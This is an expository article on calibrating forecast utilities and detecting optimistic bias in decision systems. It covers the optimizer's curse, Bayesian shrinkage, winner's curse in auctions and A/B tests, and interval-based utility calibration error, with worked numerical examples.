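# Calibration of Predicted Utilities and the Detection of Optimistic Bias in Decision Systems

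## Forecast utility, realised utility and systematic optimism

Many decision systems predict how good each available option would be and then take the option with the highest prediction. In decision theory, an outcome's utility is a number that represents how good it is. A system is well calibrated when the utilities it predicts agree, over many decisions, with the utilities that follow. It has an optimistic bias when its predictions are systematically too high. This bias can go unnoticed for a long time because the outcome may arrive years after the prediction, be measured in different units, or be reported to someone who never saw the prediction.

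Several fields study this problem under different names. Economists who appraise public works call it optimism bias, demand planners call it forecast bias, researchers in reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) call it overestimation, and people who test language models call it overconfidence.

### Three systems that act on predictions

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), guidance for British government departments, requires officials to estimate the value to society of each shortlisted spending option and rank the options by it. A companion document, *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), works through an imaginary "Option Willow", which costs £2 million at the outset and then runs for five years. Adjusted for inflation and discounted (giving less weight to later sums), its benefits come to £3,540,000 and its costs to £2,959,000, so its forecast net value is £581,000.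 Officials must also weigh risks, effects they cannot price, and who gains or loses, so they may not choose the highest-ranked option.

Game-playing programs come closer to the pure case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned its games by playing against itself. Its value function estimates the expected result from a board position as a single number, and the program uses these estimates to guide its search for a move. In chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 (*Diversifying AI*, 2023).

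A software agent, here a language model that edits code and runs commands by itself, can forecast its own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who wants to know the odds that an agent can fix an error in a login service before she delegates the job. The agent estimates 72% before writing any code, but its fix fails. If a working fix counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, the forecast utility is 0.72 and the realised utility is 0.

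### The three quantities and the sign of the error

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, puts the general case in a few symbols. An agent sees an observation $o$ but not the state of the world $s$. It takes an action $a$ and receives the utility $u(s,a)$. It has a predictor $\hat p(s|o)$, which gives a probability to every possible state, while the real chances are $p(s|o)$. From these come three quantities:

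- Forecast utility is the average utility under the predictor, with each state weighted by its predicted probability: $\hat U(a|o)=\sum_{s} u(s,a)\,\hat p(s|o)$. The agent takes the action that makes this highest.
- True expected utility is the same average under the real chances, $U(a|o)=\sum_{s} u(s,a)\,p(s|o)$.
- Realised utility is $u(s,a)$ itself, for the one state that turns out to hold.

The forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* traces the use of the word "true" in decision analysis to work by Dennis Lindley and colleagues in 1979. What counts as true depends on what someone has observed, so a person who has read a finished patch line by line faces different chances from one who has read only the bug report.

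Nobody observes the true expected utility, so forecasts are usually compared with realised utility instead. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does this with real robots, subtracting the return that the robot went on to collect from the value that the system had predicted, and treats the return only as a reference. Realised utility differs from true expected utility by luck, which tends to cancel over many separate cases, so the mean difference shows roughly how far the forecasts exceed the true expected utility on average.

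Forecast error, throughout what follows, is forecast utility minus realised utility:

$$e=\hat U(a|o)-u(s,a).$$

A positive error means the forecast was too high. The textbook chapter *Error measures* also subtracts demand from the forecast, so a forecast of 10 and demand of 8 give an error of 2. But it warns that statisticians and machine-learning researchers commonly subtract the other way round, as an earlier chapter of the same textbook does. Readers need to know which convention a table of errors uses before they interpret the signs.

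Optimistic forecasts put costs too low and benefits too high, so the ratio of actual to estimated value is above 1 for costs and below 1 for benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, calculated these ratios for 2,062 public investment projects and found that rail projects averaged 1.40 for costs and 0.66 for benefits. On a utility scale costs are negative, so both kinds of optimism give a positive error (forecast minus outcome). For example, a cost forecast of −100 and an outcome of −140 give an error of +40.

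### One gamble, and why bias needs a set of cases

Take a bet that pays 1 or nothing. A system forecasts 0.7, and the bet pays nothing. The error is +0.7, which looks bad. But suppose that the chance of winning really was 0.7. Then the system would see an error of +0.7 in three rounds out of ten and an error of −0.3 in the other seven, and the expected error would be

$$0.3\times 0.7+0.7\times(-0.3)=0.$$

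Even a perfect forecast of this bet never matches the result of a single round, because each round ends in either a win or a loss and the forecast lies between the two. Suppose the forecast puts the chance of winning at 0.7 but the real chance is 0.5, so that the forecast is optimistic by 0.2. A loss then comes up five times in ten instead of three. Seeing one loss should multiply the odds that the forecast is optimistic by 5/3, which is far too little to settle whether it is.

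In March 2016, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, lost its fourth game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to NPR's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), its value network put its chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and the estimate dropped sharply at move 87. The loss alone does not show that the 70% estimate was too high, because a program with a 70% chance of winning still loses 30% of the time. NPR attributed the estimate to a failure to interpret Lee's previous move. Go players can check that explanation by analysing the position, and they could have made the same criticism if AlphaGo had won.

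Forecasts are therefore optimistically biased over a stated set of cases when their expected error over that set is above zero. Kaddour's engineer had one failed fix, which is little evidence of bias. The experiment behind the story provides stronger evidence. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed proposed fixes for 100 programming tasks and estimated, on average, a 73% chance that a fix would work, but only 35% did.

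The bias may depend on which set of cases is measured. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the model GLM-5.2 overestimated its own success by 13 percentage points on one collection of command-line tasks and by 15 on a harder one. A single case can also have a large error in the opposite direction from the average. The Karlsruhe–Bretten light-rail line in Germany, which is in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, brought 158% more benefit than its planners forecast.

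An auditor must choose which forecasts to examine without looking at their outcomes. If forecasts of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated, the mean error (forecast minus outcome) will still be +0.7 among the failures and −0.3 among the successes. Inquiries that start from a disaster have this problem because they select forecasts that were followed by a bad outcome.

### What a fair comparison needs

The forecast must be recorded before the act, and it must be the one on which the decision was based. Flyvbjerg and Bester use the estimate at the time of the decision to build. They credit the rule to Don Pickrell, who had applied it to ten transit investments and argued that later revisions are irrelevant because they had no influence on the decision to proceed. In the login example, the forecast chance of a software agent's success rose from 72% before the work to 78% during it and 92% on review of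 the finished patch. Only the first forecast bears on whether to delegate the job. The forecast must also come from a document rather than from memory. Flyvbjerg and Bester accepted only figures with written evidence, and still rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because nobody could tell which year or which prices the numbers referred to.

Forecast and outcome must also be on the same utility scale. If Willow goes exactly to plan, adding up its yearly benefits and costs in the money of each year, without discounting or correcting for inflation, gives a surplus of about £1,035,000. The forecast of £581,000 then looks far too pessimistic, even though every benefit and cost was as predicted. The same problem arises in games. AlphaGo's 70% is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 but 0.4 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1 (if draws are impossible), so subtracting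 an outcome on one scale from a forecast on the other gives a meaningless result.

The time horizon has to match as well. If an auditor assessed Willow after three years, the project would show a discounted deficit of about £390,000, even with everything on plan. Real projects rarely have records for their whole life, so Flyvbjerg and Bester use the benefits of the first year of operation as a stand-in. Critics call this too narrow, since use of a new line may build up slowly. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects which start below forecast mostly stay there. More than five years after it opened, for example, the Channel tunnel carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its opening year. This defence is reasonable for large infrastructure but would be poor for, say, a research programme whose benefits all come at the end.

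Finally, someone or something other than the forecaster must measure the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues used software tests to determine whether a patch worked, and gave the forecasting agents read-only access so that they could not see the results. If they had used the reviewing agent's 92% as the outcome, the error in the original 72% forecast would have been −0.20 instead of the true +0.72. The same concern applies to public works. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) accuse the promoters of very large projects of misinforming parliaments and the public to get approval, which is a reason to have someone else count the passengers afterwards.

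Even a careful comparison covers only the options that were chosen, because a rejected railway, for example, has no outcome to compare with its forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester point out that if only proposals that look good on paper go ahead, the recorded estimates will tend to be too high even when every estimate was honest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for systems that choose the option with the highest estimate.

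### What can pass for optimism

A large set of cases protects against luck only to the extent that the cases are independent, because the same bad luck can affect all of them at once. If a recession reduces passenger numbers on forty new railways in the same year, the forty positive errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty.

Poor discrimination, the inability to rank better options above worse ones, is a different fault, and a forecaster can have either without the other. *Error measures* gives an example in which monthly demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has a mean error of zero but doesn't distinguish good months from bad ones. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always too low, but it ranks the months correctly. Adding one unit to this second forecast makes it optimistic by 0.5 without changing the order. Whether a uniform shift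 does harm depends on the decision. If every option in Willow's appraisal were valued £600,000 too high, officials would still pick the best one, but they might not see that it loses money and that they should build nothing.

Flyvbjerg and Bester use "optimism" only for honest error and call deliberate inflation "strategic misrepresentation". The definition here covers both because forecast errors alone are not enough to distinguish them, though choosing a remedy may well require doing so.

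Some scores are high on purpose and are not forecasts at all. A system that always takes the option with the best average so far may never learn that a neglected option is better. Designers therefore often add a bonus for unfamiliarity. One standard rule of this kind, UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"), scores an option by

$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

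where $n$ is the number of times the system has tried that option and $t$ the number of trials of all options together. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. An option with an average of 0.60 over 100 trials gets a score of about 0.90. A rival with an average of 0.50 over 4 trials gets about 2.02, and so the system tries the rival next. No reward can reach 2.02, and nobody expects it to. The score expresses how much the system might gain by finding out.

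AlphaZero's search uses a related rule, PUCT, to decide which moves to examine, and separately keeps a running average of the values found for each move. A test for optimism has to compare outcomes with that average, or with the output of the value function, and leave out the bonus. An average of 0.50 can itself be too high, even without the bonus. Tests for pessimism need the same care. Simeone describes agents that act on a worst-case value, which the true expected utility should exceed with high probability. Outcomes that regularly exceed this value are therefore not evidence that the agent's forecasts are pessimistic.

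### Three levels of calibration

Average calibration holds when forecast utility and realised utility have the same mean over a stated set of cases. Calibration given the forecast holds when, among cases with the same forecast utility, the mean realised utility equals that forecast. Individual calibration holds when each forecast equals the expected utility given that case's own chances. If half of an agent's tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%, a forecast of 50% for every task has average calibration and calibration given the forecast, but it is wrong for every task.

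## Why choosing the highest estimate leads to disappointment

A system's forecasts can be right on average over all its options and still be too high, on average, for the options it chooses. Smith and Winkler call this effect the optimizer's curse.

### The argument and its proof

Smith and Winkler consider a decision maker with $n$ options. Option $i$ has a true expected utility $\mu_i$, and an analysis produces an estimate of it, $V_i$, which serves as the forecast utility. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints the pages that set this up. The analysis there might cost 50,000 dollars, while finding the true values might cost millions. The argument has three premises:

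- The estimates are noisy, so $V_i$ usually differs from $\mu_i$.
- Each estimate is unbiased: $E[V_i\mid\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n]=\mu_i$. If the analyst could repeat the study many times on the same options, the estimates of each option would average out at its true value.
- The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate. Call it $i^*$.

From these it follows that the estimate of the chosen option is too high in expectation. To prove it, let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

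$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Averaged over the noise, the last term is zero, since the estimate of $b$ is unbiased and noise doesn't affect which option is truly best. The average of the first term, which is the expected error, is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever noise can give another option a higher estimate than $b$.

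Luck in the outcome averages zero, so the chosen option's expected forecast error equals the expected amount by which its estimate exceeds its true expected value. Smith and Winkler call this amount the expected disappointment.

The second premise describes each option before anyone compares the estimates. The highest estimate is probably highest partly because the option is good and partly because its error was favourable, and the decision maker cannot tell how much is due to each.

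### How large the disappointment is

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is below 0 only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.85. Since every option is worth 0, the expected disappointment is also about 0.85. For errors with a different standard deviation, it is about 85% of that standard deviation.

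The figure is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It grows more slowly as options are added, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook's figure of about 2 for thirty options. Reinforcement learning researchers call this effect maximisation bias.

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because real differences make it easier to pick the right one. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, but published incorrect disappointment figures. Tim Nieman, a consultant, spotted the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it.

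| Separation $\Delta$ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment as corrected in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a separation of 1.0, the disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 given in the paper. The paper's original numbers still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reprint them twelve years after the correction.

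The correction attributes the mistake to the simulation model without saying more. A distinction in Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, suggests what happened. They separate the winning estimate's excess over the chosen option's own value from its excess over the value of the best option. The two differ by the regret, which is what the decision maker loses by not having chosen the best option:

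$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}=(V_{i^*}-\mu_b)+(\mu_b-\mu_{i^*}).$$

When the separation is 2.0, the highest estimate averages about 2.05, which exceeds the best option's value by 0.05, the figure printed in 2006. The decision maker also picks a wrong option 8% of the time, nearly always the middle one, and loses 2 by doing so, for an average regret of 0.16. Adding this regret to the 0.05 gives 0.21, the corrected figure. The original simulation seems to have left out the regret.

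Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage. In their simplest illustration, two equally good options each have an estimate that is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. When the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.5. When the errors always agree, the expected disappointment is 0. When they are always opposite, one option always looks 1 better than it is, and the disappointment is 1.

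The optimizer's curse persists when a decision maker averages over many small choices. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, discusses a decision tree in which chance first puts the decision maker into one of many situations, each with two options whose payoffs are uncertain. Taking the option with the higher estimate in every situation and averaging those estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. If the two options are always equally good and the errors are as above, the expected overstatement is 0.56 however many situations there are, though the average becomes less variable as situations are added. Gelman had published this analysis with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler, and regards their paper and Smith and Winkler's as cases of one principle.

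### Oil leases and other forerunners

In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described what they called the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Atlantic Richfield had once won everything it bid for in a sale of drilling rights, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. The engineers reasoned that when many companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to win it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high. A 1975 paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, confirmed the claim in a formal model and extended it well beyond oil leases.

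An auction and Smith and Winkler's decision problem both select the highest of several noisy estimates. In an auction, many people estimate the value of one prize, while in the decision problem, one person estimates the values of many options. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two forms of the auction problem. In the severe form, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the mild form, which corresponds to the optimizer's curse, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still make a profit.

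Thaler describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson that shows how little the average estimate can reveal about the winner's. Business students in 48 auctions bid for jars of coins and similar objects, each worth 8 dollars. Their average estimate was only 5.13 dollars, but the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars. An auditor who checked all the students' estimates together would have found them too pessimistic and missed the optimism that cost the winners money.

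Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. Walter Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of 192,128 dollars per lease. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues studied the same sales with a different discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, and found profits. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids, so overvaluation is still a plausible explanation for part of what these firms paid.

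In 1974, Keith Brown extended the idea from auctions to a firm's own investments, arguing that the few projects a firm adopts will tend to earn less than projected. J. Richard Harrison and James March generalised this in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise", and found that the shortfall grows with uncertainty and the number of alternatives. Thaler applies their result to hiring. A department that interviews more candidates will hire a better one, but that person is also more likely to fall short of the department's expectations.

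Managers perceive such a pattern. In *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of financial officers at large American firms, 80% of whom thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of the respondents, 37% thought the overestimates were intentional and 36% attributed them to inexperience. Brown's argument offers another explanation that requires neither intent nor inexperience, at least if the officers were thinking of projects that had gone ahead.

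### The Bayesian remedy

Subtracting a fixed amount from the highest estimate, such as 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options, does not reliably correct the bias. The right amount depends on how far apart the true values are, which the decision maker generally doesn't know and is using the estimates to judge.

Smith and Winkler instead treat each estimate as evidence, an approach they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before the analysis, the decision maker states a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options usually vary. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the estimates, and the decision maker ranks the options by their posterior means, the average true values given the prior and all the estimates.

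For normal distributions the calculation is short. Let the true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, all independent. Then

$$E[\mu_i\mid V_i]=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,m+\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,V_i.$$

This moves each estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. Statisticians call the movement shrinkage.

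One commenter on the forum post objected that the adjusted numbers are just a new batch of estimates, so that choosing the highest of them should bring the problem back. It doesn't, as long as the prior and the error model are right. Write $M_i=E[\mu_i\mid V]$ for the posterior mean of option $i$ given the full list of estimates $V$, and let $i^*$ now be the option with the highest posterior mean. Anyone who knows $V$ also knows which option that is. Given $V$, the choice is therefore fixed, and

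$$E[\mu_{i^*}-M_{i^*}\mid V]=0.$$

This holds for every possible list of estimates. The overall average is the average of these conditional averages over all the lists (the tower property of probability), so it is zero too. The same proof covers any way of choosing that uses only $V$, including picking the option with the lowest or third-highest estimate.

The raw estimates lack this property because they are unbiased only in the sense that, if the true values are fixed and the noise varies, the estimates average to the true values. When choosing, the decision maker instead knows the estimates and is uncertain about the true values.

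Suppose there are three options whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimation errors also have variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2, and the highest of the three averages $0.85\times\sqrt2$, or about 1.20. The formula halves every estimate, so the highest posterior mean averages 0.60, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. Someone who believes the raw estimates therefore expects, on average, twice the value they get, and using posterior means removes this bias.

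In the terms of the previous section, the raw estimates have average calibration over all the options, since estimates and true values both average 0. But they lack calibration given the forecast, because options with an estimate of 2 are worth 1 on average and options with an estimate of −2 are worth −1. Over all the options, the pessimistic errors at the bottom balance the optimistic ones at the top. A decision maker who chooses only from the top therefore relies on estimates that are too high on average.

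Both people in the example choose the same option, because halving every number leaves the order unchanged. Gelman likewise says the curse is a problem with the naive valuation, not the decision. That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, but shrinkage can change the choice when some are more reliable than others. Another commenter on the forum post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with the number of coins plus random noise. One label reads 50 and has almost no noise. The other nine are very noisy and range from 36 to 60, although each of those boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins when they could have had 50.

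The same issue arises whenever a firm compares a new idea with one it knows well. In an example of Rasmusen's, the firm's current policy is worth 100. New policies are worth 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the staff's estimates of them have errors of the same size. A new policy estimated at 110 then has a posterior mean of 100, halfway between 90 and 110. The firm should therefore reject any new policy estimated to be less than 10% better than its current one, which can seem too cautious to people who take the estimates at face value.

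### What happens when the prior is wrong

The remedy depends on an accurate prior. Suppose the decision maker in the three-option example assumes a prior variance of 4 when the right value is 1. The formula then multiplies each estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The winning option's forecast utility averages 0.96, but its true value still averages 0.60, so the forecast is about 0.36 too high on average. If the assumed variance were 0.25, the forecast would average 0.24, which is about 0.36 too low. With the right variance but a prior mean of 1 instead of 0, every option's forecast would be 0.5 too high, including those of the options the decision maker rejects. All of these errors occur even though the decision maker applies Bayes' rule correctly.

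The decision maker can partly check whether the prior is right by looking at the spread of the estimates. In the example, the estimates should have a variance of 2 if the prior variance is 1, and a variance of 5 if it is 4. Three estimates are too few to distinguish 2 from 5 reliably, but several hundred from comparable decisions are enough.

This check works only if the error variance is known independently. Estimates with a variance of 5 could be accurate estimates of widely varying true values, in which case the formula should multiply each by 0.8, or poor estimates of similar true values, in which case it should multiply each by 0.2. An analyst who underrates the noise will mistake it for real differences between options and shrink the estimates too little. In a one-off decision about, say, a new type of railway, neither the error variance nor the variance of the true values is well known,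 so the correction is largely a matter of judgement. Records of past forecasts and outcomes can then help to show whether optimism remains.

Ben-Haim raises this objection, asking where the probability distributions come from, and proposes an alternative that needs no prior. The decision maker sets the lowest acceptable value, $q_c$, and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the largest multiple of its error scale before its value fell below $q_c$. For an option with estimate $V_i$ and error scale $s_i$, this robustness is $(V_i-q_c)/s_i$, or zero if that is negative. For example, one of the coin boxes is labelled 50 with an error scale of 1, and another is labelled 60 with an error scale of 20. If the decision maker needs at least 40 coins, the first box has a robustness of 10 and the second has 1, so the first is chosen. If the decision maker needs 55, the first has 0 and the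 second has 0.25, so the second is chosen. The method can improve a choice when no credible prior exists, but it requires a threshold and an error scale, and it does not produce a corrected forecast to compare with the outcome.

### Winning experiments on the web

Large websites are among the best places to use the Bayesian remedy. They run thousands of A/B tests, in which they show a new version of a product to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others. They can measure the noise in each result because assignment is random and sample sizes are known, and they can estimate the prior from their many past experiments.

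Companies usually launch the changes that did well, which introduces selection bias. *MUSE* (2025) cites 2018 work by Minyong Lee and Milan Shen showing that a company that adds up the measured effects of only its statistically significant experiments will overstate their total effect.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a way of correcting such estimates in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed it in a longer paper of the same title. Both papers compare three methods. The simplest uses each result without adjustment. "Global shrinkage" applies the normal formula above with one prior for all experiments. "Hybrid shrinkage", the new method, gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of the measured effect. With a prior mean of 0 and both variances set to 1, global shrinkage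 turns a measured effect of 1 into 0.5 and an effect of 10 into 5. Hybrid shrinkage turns them into about 0.33 and 9.6, so it shrinks small effects more but barely changes very large ones.

The longer paper first simulates 10,000 experiments in which the prior is exactly right, and keeps those that pass a conventional significance test. The face-value estimates of these winners are too high on average, while the errors of global shrinkage centre on zero, as the tower property predicts. The simulations then break the assumptions in several ways:

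- When the true effects are larger on average than the prior assumes, global shrinkage pulls them down too far.
- When a few true effects are much larger than a normal distribution would allow, global shrinkage does the same to the real successes. In the extreme case it performs worse than making no correction.
- When the company selects on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but uses only the revenue result to estimate the effect on revenue, global shrinkage again goes too far if the two effects are correlated. A good result on clicks is evidence of a good effect on revenue, and the posterior mean leaves that evidence out.

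The last case shows why the posterior has to use everything that influenced the choice. In a related example from Mudd and colleagues, a company tests a single change to a recommender system many times and keeps only the results that pass the launch criteria. An estimate based on those results needs an explicit correction for selection, because the discarded results were evidence about the same effect.

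The hybrid had lower bias and lower mean squared error than the face-value estimates in all three kinds of simulation, but global shrinkage does better than the hybrid when the simple prior is right. The hybrid's prior depends partly on the same result it corrects, so the tower property does not guarantee that its forecasts are unbiased after selection.

The field test used 167 real experiments, each of which the company had repeated on a new sample. Measured against the repeats, the mean absolute error (in thousandths) was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 with global shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid, which is 21% lower than with no correction. The repeats are noisy too, so no method could have reduced the error to zero. The result is good evidence that shrinkage makes estimates more accurate, but it doesn't show how much optimism it removed, because mean absolute error counts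 overestimates and underestimates alike. The 2025 paper also reports that nominal 90% intervals had 92% coverage without correction and 91% with either correction, so selection had not visibly damaged the uncorrected intervals in this collection.

Berman and his co-authors simulated experiments with two versions and compared several corrections, including cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another. No method was best throughout. When the versions were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in this kind of work, the uncorrected estimate was best because noise then seldom changes which version wins. If the decision maker only needs to pick the better version, and not to forecast its value, Berman and his co-authors recommend the uncorrected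 estimates whenever the versions differ at all, because these use all the data for the comparison.

Correcting an estimate for bias can also make it less precise. A company that has already optimised its current version may need some confidence that a challenger is better before paying to switch. Removing the bias from the challenger's estimate can increase the variance so much that the company can no longer tell whether the challenger is better, and it may then reject a worthwhile change.

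## Calibration on average and at each level of forecast utility

The students who bid for jars of coins guessed too low on average, but the winners overpaid. Whether forecasts count as calibrated therefore depends on which cases go into the average.

Average calibration over a set of cases means $E[\hat U-u]=0$, and calibration given the forecast means $E[u\mid \hat U=v]=v$ for every value $v$ that the system forecasts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats the two as one idea applied to different sets. Forecasts of yes-or-no events are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. Which sets matter depends on what the forecasts are for.

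### A hundred projects worth 50 each

Suppose 100 projects are each worth 50, and a system forecasts 60 for half of them and 40 for the other half. The errors are +10 and −10, so their mean is zero and the forecasts are calibrated on average. A ministry then funds every project with a forecast above 50. It expects 3,000 from its fifty projects and gets 2,500. Each project falls short of its forecast by 10, and since the example involves no chance, the same shortfall will occur next year.

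The forecasts are not calibrated at each level, because projects forecast at 60 and projects forecast at 40 both turn out to be worth 50. If they had been calibrated at each level, no threshold could have led to disappointment on average, because a threshold rule accepts or rejects all projects with the same forecast together, and the mean error at each accepted level would have been zero.

This protection can fail when a system chooses between options. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between A and B. It always forecasts 50 for A. Its forecast for B is 60 half the time and 40 half the time, and is always right. A is always worth the same as B. Over all the options, calibration given the forecast is perfect, since A is worth 50 on average. But the system picks A only when B's forecast is 40, and A is then also worth 40, so half of the system's choices are worth 10 less than forecast.

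An audit should therefore check that, among the options the system chose, those with a forecast of $v$ were worth $v$ on average. Smith and Winkler's posterior means pass this check when the prior is right, because they are conditioned on the whole list of estimates. In the example, a forecaster who used B's forecast to value A would have said 40.

### The worst interval of forecasts

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, turn calibration given the forecast into a quantity that an auditor can estimate. They consider a classifier, a program that gives a probability to each possible label of, say, an image. A user acts on these probabilities and receives a utility that depends on the classifier's output and the true label. The forecast utility $\hat U$ is the average utility under the classifier's probabilities. The utility calibration error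 is

$$\mathrm{UC}=\sup_{I}\Big|E\big[(u-\hat U)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat U\in I\}\big]\Big|.$$

Here $I$ ranges over all intervals of forecast utility, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\hat U\in I\}$ is 1 when the forecast is in the interval and 0 otherwise. The expression between the bars is the mean error in the interval multiplied by the share of cases that fall in it. UC is the largest absolute value of this product over all intervals.

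For the hundred projects, an interval that contains 60 but not 40 has a mean error of 10 points and holds half the cases, so it gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. An interval that contains 40 but not 60 also gives 5, and one that contains both levels gives 0, so UC is 5.

Because UC multiplies each error by its share of cases, rare errors add little to it, even when they are large. A funder who accepts only the fraction $q$ of projects above some threshold has an average disappointment of at most $\mathrm{UC}/q$. For the ministry this bound is $5/0.5=10$, which equals its actual average disappointment. But for a funder who accepts one project in a hundred, a UC of 0.5 points is compatible with an average disappointment of 50. A selective system therefore needs a much smaller UC, or an audit of only the options it accepts.

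Hegazy and colleagues prove a guarantee for users who act whenever the forecast utility is at least a threshold $t$. If the loss from each wrong decision is the distance between $t$ and the realised utility, no order-preserving remapping of the forecasts can reduce the expected loss by more than $2\,\mathrm{UC}$. If the ministry's threshold is 60, each of the fifty funded projects falls 10 short, which is an average loss of 5 over all hundred projects. Remapping every forecast to 50 would stop the funding and eliminate this loss, and the reduction of 5 is within the bound of 10.

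They also show that, when utilities lie between −1 and 1, the average distance between the forecasts and the nearest set of perfectly calibrated forecasts is at most $\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{UC}}+\mathrm{UC}$. This bound can be very loose. Dividing the project values by 100 gives a UC of 0.05 and a bound of 0.68, but the forecasts are only 0.1 from the correct value of 0.5. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, UC would have to be about 0.001.

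The usual alternative is to sort forecasts into bins and average the absolute value of each bin's mean error. The result depends on where the bin boundaries are. For the hundred projects, the binned error is 10 with a boundary at 50, but 0 with a single bin from 30 to 70. Hegazy and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kumar and co-authors that for any choice of bins, there is a classifier whose binned error differs from its true error by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

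Searching over all intervals takes little computation, and the auditor doesn't have to choose boundaries. The auditor sorts the cases by forecast, adds up the errors in that order (taking equal forecasts in one step), and finds the difference between the highest and lowest points of the running total. Dividing this difference by the number of cases gives UC. For the projects, the total starts at 0, falls to −500 after the forecasts of 40, and returns to 0, so UC is 500/100 = 5. The sampling error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of cases and does not depend on the number of labels.

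A tiny change to the forecasts can cause a large change in the error measured by the interval search, a defect it shares with binned measures. Gopalan and Hu (2025) argue in their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that this should not happen. Suppose half of a set of projects are worth 100, half are worth 0, and all have a forecast of 50. UC is then 0. If the forecasts rise by 0.001 for the good projects and fall by 0.001 for the bad ones, UC jumps to about 25, even though the new forecasts are, if anything, more useful.

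Calibration for one utility function does not carry over to another. Hegazy and colleagues tested corrections to an image classifier with 1,000 categories, using 1,500 randomly drawn utility functions from each of two families. One correction, vector scaling, gave the best results when the utility depended on how highly the classifier had ranked the true label, but the worst when each label had a fixed payoff.

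### Keeping the sign

UC treats optimism and pessimism alike because of the absolute value. Someone looking for optimism needs the signed version, with forecast minus outcome as before:

$$\mathrm{UC}^{+}=\sup_{I}\,E\big[(\hat U-u)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat U\in I\}\big].$$

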